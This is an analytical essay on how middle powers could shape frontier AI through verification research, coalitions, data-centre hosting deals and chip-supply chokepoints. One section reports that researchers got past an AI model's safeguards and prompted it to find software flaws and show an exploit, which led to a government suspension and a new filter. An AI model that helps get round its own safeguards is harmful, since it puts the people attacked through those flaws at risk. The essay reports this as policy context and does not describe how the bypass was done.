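The research proposal in the same article depends less on trust. Early results suggest that patterns of electricity use can help distinguish AI training from other computing. Australia could test the method under working conditions in its 160 data centres, and it has an office in Canberra that already handles nuclear and chemical verification. Australia's AI institute has no explicit mandate for this work, so someone would first have to persuade the government to pay for it. An engineer could build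 a reliable instrument before any treaty existed, and it would be useful to whichever countries later carried out inspections, but without a treaty it would have little effect on frontier AI.

### Coalitions without the superpowers

ControlAI and the London AI company Conjecture have proposed that middle powers sign a binding agreement without waiting for the US or China. It would take effect once its members account for at least 20% of world GDP and 20% of world population. Members would restrict exports of AI hardware and software to countries outside the agreement and restrict imports of AI services from them. If an outsider continued dangerous research towards superintelligence, members would increase the pressure together, from targeted sanctions to full economic isolation. In extreme cases, they could claim a right of self-defence. Conjecture and ControlAI expect staying out to become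 more damaging as membership grows, until one superpower joins and the other finds it too damaging to remain alone.

The population threshold is harder to reach than the economic one. The six G7 countries other than the US produce about 18% of world GDP but have only about 5% of the world's people. Adding India would take the group past both thresholds, to roughly 22% of GDP and 23% of population. Without India, the six would need about half a dozen other very populous countries, such as Indonesia, Pakistan, Brazil and Nigeria, to reach the population threshold. India does not look like a promising recruit. During the New Delhi summit it joined Pax Silica, an American-led alliance on chip supply chains (Fortune, 2026). Ravindran, who doesn't speak for the government, would like India to join the US and China at the frontier if it can.

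Leicht says the plan is honest about what it would take to stop development from outside, and thinks this shows that it can't work. His first objection is that each member would gain a great deal by defecting. The US could offer one country chips or a trade deal, and that country would escape the penalties while the others kept bearing the cost. American industry already applies pressure country by country. Ten technology lobby groups have filed 260 complaints with US trade negotiators about rules in more than 40 countries, according to the Canadian Centre for Policy Alternatives. Those rules concern data flows and digital taxes, which threaten American companies much less than an embargo would.

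One of the plan's proponents, replying to critics online, accepted that the first version had not dealt with this problem and suggested very heavy penalties for members that defect. These would make leaving harder, but they would also make governments more reluctant to join, and the remaining members would have to impose them while facing the same temptation. He argued more persuasively that a government has little to gain from a trade deal if it expects superintelligence to destroy it or leave it entirely at Washington's mercy. Miotti (2026), in *We Need an International Treaty to Ban Superintelligence*, likewise argues that no country has an interest in building AI that could wipe out humanity. If enough leaders came to believe this, the incentive to defect would be much weaker. The coalition therefore depends on persuading heads of government about the risk, and ControlAI's briefings of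 lawmakers are an early step towards that.

Leicht's second objection is that no US government would let other countries dictate what it does on AI. Economic pressure might also fail when the coalition needed it most, because a superpower that believed it was two years from superintelligence would accept enormous losses to get there. The proponents answer that sanctions could still slow the work and buy time, and that self-defence would remain a last resort. But the US and China both have nuclear weapons, so a threat of force against either would be hard to believe, and extremely dangerous if it were believed. MIRI, which has a separate proposal, argues that an agreement could hold without every country if its members controlled advanced chips, chip factories and cloud access. American companies design most of those chips and run most of the largest cloud services, so a coalition would be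 far stronger with the US in it.

He also thinks campaigning for such plans does harm, because Americans will see it as an attempt to regulate their companies behind US voters' backs. ControlAI lobbies Congress openly, which weakens that charge, though an American politician could still make it.

In September 2025 more than 200 prominent people, including Nobel laureates, called for UN red lines, urging governments to agree by the end of 2026 on AI uses and behaviours that should never be allowed. Supporters hope governments will have a framework ready when a crisis makes AI an urgent political issue. Leicht replies that most people with real power over AI haven't heard of the call, and that the UN can't act against the wishes of a major power.

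Heads of government have since moved somewhat closer to the campaigners. *Dutch government publishes frontier AI control call* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that in September 2026 the leaders of 21 countries and the European Commission called for mandatory testing of frontier AI and a possible international oversight body. A diplomat or adviser can help get a leader to sign such a statement, which campaigners in that country can then quote. The statement doesn't oblige developers to submit models for testing; that would take national laws or a treaty.

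Many countries have little part in these summits, standards bodies and coalitions. A Nigerian who works on AI governance objected that Leicht's advice to concentrate on national interests assumes a country already has a place in the discussion. He wrote that Nigeria has about 220 million people and a strong financial technology industry, but almost no representation in decisions about AI, because others built the fellowships, think tanks and funding networks without it. The membership lists are consistent with his complaint, though they don't prove that anyone shut Nigeria out. Kenya is the only African country in the testing network, and Nigeria is not among the countries that endorsed the New Delhi declaration. Nigerians who want to influence other countries through these bodies first need a seat in them.

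## Bargaining with data centres and supply chains, and the case for national strategy work

Some middle powers can offer AI companies the land, electricity and quick approvals they badly need for data centres. In a typical hosting deal, the government supplies the site, the grid connection and the permits, and a US company builds there, often with a local partner. The government asks for something in return, such as investment, chips or guaranteed service.

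Companies value speed most. In *The Compute Coalition*, Phillips-Robins and Winter-Levy (2026) estimate that a one-year delay would cost a 100-megawatt US data centre more than $500 million, or over 5% of its lifetime value, which is more than doubling its electricity price would cost. If those figures hold elsewhere, a country that can open such a site a year sooner than its rivals could impose conditions costing the company several hundred million dollars and still be the better choice. But if those conditions delay approval, each month of delay reduces that advantage by about $40 million.

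### What the Gulf states have agreed to

The United Arab Emirates has one of the largest projects, a five-gigawatt AI campus in Abu Dhabi led by the Emirati company G42. The U.S. Department of Commerce announced it in May 2025 in *UAE and US Presidents attend the unveiling of Phase 1*. At full size, the campus could use power equal to a quarter of the country's current demand (Zanon, 2026, *UAE's AI power advantage faces its biggest test yet*). The first gigawatt, known as Stargate UAE, is for OpenAI.

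The UAE accepted conditions in this bargain as well as setting them. It agreed to cut its AI ties with China and invest in American data centres in return for Nvidia chips and other US technology, according to The Straits Times' *UAE revises AI data center plan after Iranian attacks, sources say* (2026). None of these reported terms concerns how OpenAI trains or tests its models.

The site is still under construction. In November 2026 Epoch AI's *OpenAI Stargate UAE* listed no operating capacity there, and projected 200 megawatts by December and the full gigawatt by early 2028. These are estimates, since Epoch AI's newest satellite image was a year old. War has made the location riskier. Iranian attacks in March damaged two Amazon data centres in the UAE and one in Bahrain, and in April Iran's armed forces named Stargate UAE as a potential target. The later phases will probably be a network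 of smaller sites, some perhaps underground, although G42 told Reuters work was progressing as planned. Phillips-Robins and Winter-Levy rank the UAE and the US highest among host countries, but the UAE falls to fourth if the war delays its projects by 18 months.

Saudi Arabia's state-backed company Humain is continuing with plans for more than six gigawatts of data centre capacity, according to Al-Eqtisadiah (2026), though Gulf projects also depend on foreign partners. The region's money may be a stronger bargaining tool than its land. Gulf funds are reportedly discussing a share in a $20 billion to $30 billion financing round for OpenAI (Lee, 2026, *OpenAI expands Abu Dhabi partnerships across energy, government, investment*). An investor on that scale could ask for safety commitments as well as a financial return.

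### Who controls a data centre

Australia has attracted data centre commitments that could exceed A$100 billion. Hannah Merchant, a fellow at the Centre for the Governance of AI, thinks the government confuses hosting data centres with controlling AI. Her report, *Sovereignty through managed dependence* (Merchant, 2026), gives the example of an A$7 billion partnership between OpenAI and the Australian company NEXTDC. The table lists it alongside the Emirati site.

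| | Stargate UAE | NEXTDC and OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Building | G42 | NEXTDC |
| Chips | Probably G42, subject to US export controls | Microsoft |
| Cloud service | OpenAI and Oracle | Microsoft |
| Model | OpenAI | OpenAI |

Phillips-Robins and Winter-Levy argue that the countries hosting data centres will shape who controls AI and what values it contains. Judging by the table, a host gets little say over either unless it negotiates for one. US law applies to American cloud companies wherever their servers are, so the US government could order one to restrict service in Sydney. Australian law and the company's contracts might offer some protection, but Merchant sees no guarantee that Australia would win such a conflict.

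Hosting data centres can therefore deepen a country's dependence. As hospitals and ministries come to rely on a local data centre, they lose more if its American operator withdraws. Amazon will run Australia's A$2 billion cloud for top-secret government data. The cloud should open in 2027, and the government has no alternative platform at that level of secrecy.

### The suspension of June 2026

In June 2026, a US government order cut off all users of two leading models, whichever country their data centre was in. Anthropic had released the two models, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, on 9 June. They share an underlying model, but Fable had strong safeguards for general use, while Mythos went only to a small group of trusted organisations for defensive cyber security.

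Three days later the US government ordered Anthropic to suspend access for all foreign nationals, inside or outside the country, including the company's own foreign employees. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) said the letter cited national security but gave no specifics. Bloomberg's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026) reported that a US official confirmed the Commerce Department had sent it. Anthropic could not reliably check its users' nationality in real time, so it shut off both models for everyone, including Americans. Its older models stayed available.

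The government had learned that Amazon researchers got around Fable's safeguards and prompted the model to find software flaws and, in one case, to show how to exploit one. Anthropic objected that less capable models could do the same, and that recalling models over such narrow findings would halt new releases across the industry. According to its *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), Anthropic still trained a new filter that blocks the technique in more than 99% of cases.

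On 26 June the US government let some US organisations use Mythos again, and on 30 June it lifted the controls. Fable returned to users worldwide on 1 July (Stanciuc, 2026, *US lifts export controls on Anthropic's Fable 5, clearing the model's return*). Foreign partners in the Mythos programme had to wait while Anthropic discussed their access with the government. The government had also asked OpenAI to limit GPT-5.6 to vetted partners (Sobhan, 2026, *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models*).

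The order applied by nationality, so an Australian would have lost access to Fable even if the model ran on a server in Sydney. British users lost access too, although Britain's AI Security Institute had helped test Fable's safeguards before release. Within three weeks of one letter, the US government had a stronger safeguard and Anthropic's promise of expanded early access to future models. No middle power has comparable leverage over an American developer, which strengthens the case for working in Washington. The order may not have been justified, since by Anthropic's account the flaw was minor.

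### Managed dependence

Merchant thinks the June order shows that Australia could lose access to frontier AI at any time. She doesn't think Australia can escape this risk by building its own models. One estimate puts the cost of frontier development at about US$500 billion, while the most detailed Australian proposal is to spend A$4.5–5 billion over five years.

She proposes "managed dependence" instead, meaning that Australia would accept its reliance on the US and negotiate the terms in advance. It would seek models as capable as those available to Americans, and enough American-supplied computing capacity inside Australia to run them for sensitive work. The negotiations would have three layers:

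- With the US government, Australia would seek a technology agreement that exempts it from export controls on frontier models. The AUKUS defence pact already gives it licence-free defence trade.
- With AI developers, it would seek full-capability models, timely releases and versions that run on classified government systems.
- With data centre companies, it would offer planning approvals and grid connections in exchange for guaranteed capacity, continuity and prices.

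Australia has a memorandum with Anthropic, but Britain has stronger ones with Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, each of which commits the developer to deploying AI within government. Britain's technology agreement with the US was contingent on unrelated trade issues, which let Washington suspend it as a punishment. Merchant therefore wants Australia's agreement with the US not to depend on other issues.

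Australia also needs something to offer. According to Merchant, an asset gives leverage if the US AI industry can't function without it, can't redesign its technology to avoid it and has few other suppliers. She considers three main candidates.

Gallium is a metal used to make semiconductors, and China produces about 98% of it. A planned Australian facility at Wagerup could provide about 32% of the supply from outside China by 2028–29, and a second at Pinjarra would raise the share to 55%. Merchant's immediate recommendation is to approve the Huntly mine, which would supply Pinjarra. So an official who handles mining approvals in Perth could affect Australia's access to AI.

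Australia could also host the training of American frontier models. It is now one of several Asia-Pacific locations for running finished models. Large US cloud companies have disclosed commitments of about US$16.5 billion there, compared with US$36.2 billion in India. Training requires more trust, because dangerous new capabilities can appear during the process. Merchant points out that the US already trusts Australia to host Pine Gap, an intelligence base. But according to Phillips-Robins and Winter-Levy, Australia had no major publicly known cluster of AI chips in operation in June 2026.

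The third candidate is security testing. Merchant would limit the Australian AI Safety Institute to national security evaluations, conducted with the intelligence agencies. This would suit a small budget, but it could make recruitment harder, since most respondents to Good Ancestors' survey wanted the institute to cover broader harms as well.

Merchant concedes in her summary that none of these assets currently gives Australia the leverage it needs. In her detailed assessment, she makes one exception among critical minerals for neodymium and praseodymium, which are used in magnets for data centre equipment. Australian companies or mines could produce about 68% of the non-Chinese supply by 2030, but only if every announced plant opens on time and runs at full capacity.

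She also rules out threatening to withhold any of these things. She thinks a close ally gets better terms by being indispensable and trusted, as Australia has in defence. Britain's experience counts against relying on this. Britain is just as close an ally, but that protected neither its technology agreement nor, for a time, its institute's access to new models.

### Adding safety conditions

Nearly everything Merchant asks for would secure access to AI rather than make it safer. The closest term to a safety measure is joint testing for national security risks, such as models helping with cyberattacks or biological weapons. A host government could go further and approve a training site only if the developer agrees to report serious incidents, let outsiders test any model trained there before release, or install instruments that record how much computing a training run uses. Those instruments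 would also be a practical trial of the verification methods that the Lowy Institute wants Australia to develop.

Such terms belong in the original approval. A company that has filled a building with chips can't easily leave, which gives the government more power over that site, but adding expensive conditions then would deter the next investor.

Merchant's case for Australia as a training site rests partly on the country's record of not using such a position against US interests. Protecting a model from theft fits that record, because the US government wants it too. A rule that training must stop when a model fails a safety test might not fit, and the developer could train the model in Texas instead. Merchant would also put the access terms into the Standards for AI, the legislation due to contain the safety duties announced in November. Ministers would then be asking OpenAI for guaranteed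 service while threatening it with penalties, and might drop a safety duty in exchange for better access. An adviser who cared about safety could make a real difference in those talks.

Hosting data centres could also increase risk. If developers are short of electricity in the US, a large site in Australia or Abu Dhabi lets them train bigger models sooner. Anyone who thinks frontier AI is already advancing too fast would need to weigh this acceleration against any safety conditions the host obtains.

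### Chokepoints in the chip supply chain

The Netherlands, Taiwan, South Korea and Japan already supply things that AI developers can't do without. The likely effects of cutting off supply differ:

| | What it supplies | Likely effect of a cut-off |
|---|---|---|
| Netherlands | ASML's extreme ultraviolet machines, which print the finest circuits and have no commercial rival | New chip factories stall; existing ones run until they need parts or servicing |
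| Taiwan | TSMC's manufacturing of most leading AI chips | Production of new AI chips falls sharply almost at once |
| South Korea | Most of the high-bandwidth memory that AI chips need | Production falls as stocks run out |
| Japan | Most of the light-sensitive chemicals used in chipmaking, and much specialised equipment | Chip factories in many countries slow down within months |

Even a complete cut-off would leave existing data centres running, so developers could go on training models with the chips they had.

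Leicht calls using this kind of leverage "economically suicidal". Chips are among Taiwan's and South Korea's largest exports, and all four rely on American military support. The US could retaliate against the industry, since ASML's machines contain American components, including a light source made in San Diego. Customers would also look for other suppliers. When Japan tightened controls on exports of three chipmaking materials to South Korea in 2019, the Korean government and companies invested in domestic production and bought from elsewhere. The Netherlands has kept its most advanced machines out of China for years, but with American encouragement, so this is weak evidence about whether it could use them against the US.

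Leicht fears that governments might use this leverage anyway if AI wrecked their economies or left them feeling threatened. He sees this as a dangerous breakdown that better national planning could help prevent. The coalition plan from ControlAI and Conjecture presents restrictions on AI hardware as a way to prevent something worse. Which view is right depends largely on how likely uncontrolled AI development is to end in catastrophe. An export-control official in The Hague has real influence over the chip supply, but that influence currently affects mostly China.

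### Leicht's alternative

Leicht thinks safety advocates in middle powers should stop trying to steer American AI development, since he expects neither foreign market rules nor treaties to work. In January 2026 he urged them instead to help their own countries cope with AI by working on national strategy, defences against misuse and economic security.

Leicht's credibility argument is that the two kinds of work interfere with each other. When advocates ask a government to use its limited influence over Washington on a global cause, officials stop believing that they put the country first and discount their advice on other AI questions. American politicians also come to see safety as a European cause. Leicht says some organisations that now focus on national interests already keep quiet about their links to the safety movement.

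Leicht's account rests mainly on his own observation of the field, and the Australian case fits it only partly. Good Ancestors campaigned openly for an AI Act and still gained access to politicians, though its economic case to the Treasury was the kind of appeal to national interest that Leicht recommends.

One of his four safety reasons for the change is that misuse may hit middle powers first, because their people are rich targets and their governments have focused less on AI. Since these governments can't control the models, he expects a clear warning would lead them to pay for defences. The Medicare breach supports this to some extent, because a better-protected portal would have helped whether or not Australia could regulate OpenAI. Europe's rearmament also gives advocates a budget and a political reason for defensive technology.

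Another reason is mass poverty. If AI takes over much of a country's work, income moves from its workers to American companies. The US can tax those companies and redistribute the money, but a middle power has far less ability to do so. Leicht worries about what happens if the gap in growth rates widens from about three percentage points to ten or more. If two economies start at the same size and one grows by 2% a year, the other would be about a third larger after a decade of 5% growth, or about two and a half times as large after a decade of 12% growth.

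He also expects bad national decisions to make the world less stable. A country that gains a temporary military advantage from AI may attack while the advantage lasts, and a rival may attack first because it expects to fall behind. Either attack could disrupt chip supplies or upset relations between the US and China just as the most dangerous systems arrive.

Finally, Leicht argues that helping governments think clearly about AI is a safety priority in its own right, even if it makes them less interested in safety regulation for now. He believes a country that becomes strong by pursuing its own interests might later be able to influence AI development.

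### How well the alternative holds up

This work could succeed completely without reducing the risks of AI development. Better-protected hospitals in Canada would not stop a Californian company from training a model that nobody can control. Some defences would still help against such a model, since it might break into networks through the same weaknesses that criminals use. But someone who thinks most of the danger comes from losing control of a highly capable model should value Leicht's programme much less than someone who worries mainly about misuse, poverty and war.

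Support for domestic AI building could also intensify the race between developers. Leicht complains that safety advocates have hesitated to back European models and data centres for fear of creating another competitor. He thinks poor economics would be a good reason to hesitate, but that this fear is not. So far the fear looks exaggerated for national models. France's Mistral and Canada's Cohere are falling further behind the frontier and turning towards products for businesses, according to Merchant. The concern about intensifying the race is more realistic for data centres that serve American developers. Stargate UAE, for example, will give OpenAI another gigawatt of computing capacity, even though it won't produce an Emirati rival.

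The essay reached people who had seen no place for themselves in the field. In a first post on the EA Forum, the Canadian who had thought an American job was the only option wrote that Leicht's argument matched what a middle power can do, and asked whether anyone was already building such work. The post fits Leicht's claim that a great many capable people want to help their home countries but end up working on US policy. It is a sign of demand for this career, but not evidence that the work reduces risk.

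The jobs are more varied than "AI policy" suggests:

- trade and technology negotiators, who settle the terms of access to models
- planning and energy officials, who decide what a data centre must provide in return for approval
- security-cleared evaluators, and specialists in cyber security and biosecurity
- economists who work on tax and employment
- defence and foreign-policy analysts who take advanced AI seriously

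Many of these are ordinary government jobs, often open only to citizens, and some wouldn't mention AI in the advertisement. An applicant with a background in tax or energy may be more useful in them than someone who has read only about AI safety.

There are fewer places to do this work outside government. Leicht expects new organisations to lead it, because existing ones would find it hard to abandon their earlier positions. He wants mentorship programmes to offer projects on national strategy, and funders to support new groups and pay for AI expertise at established institutions. Until that funding is available, someone who wants to do this work at a think tank may have to raise money for their own salary.
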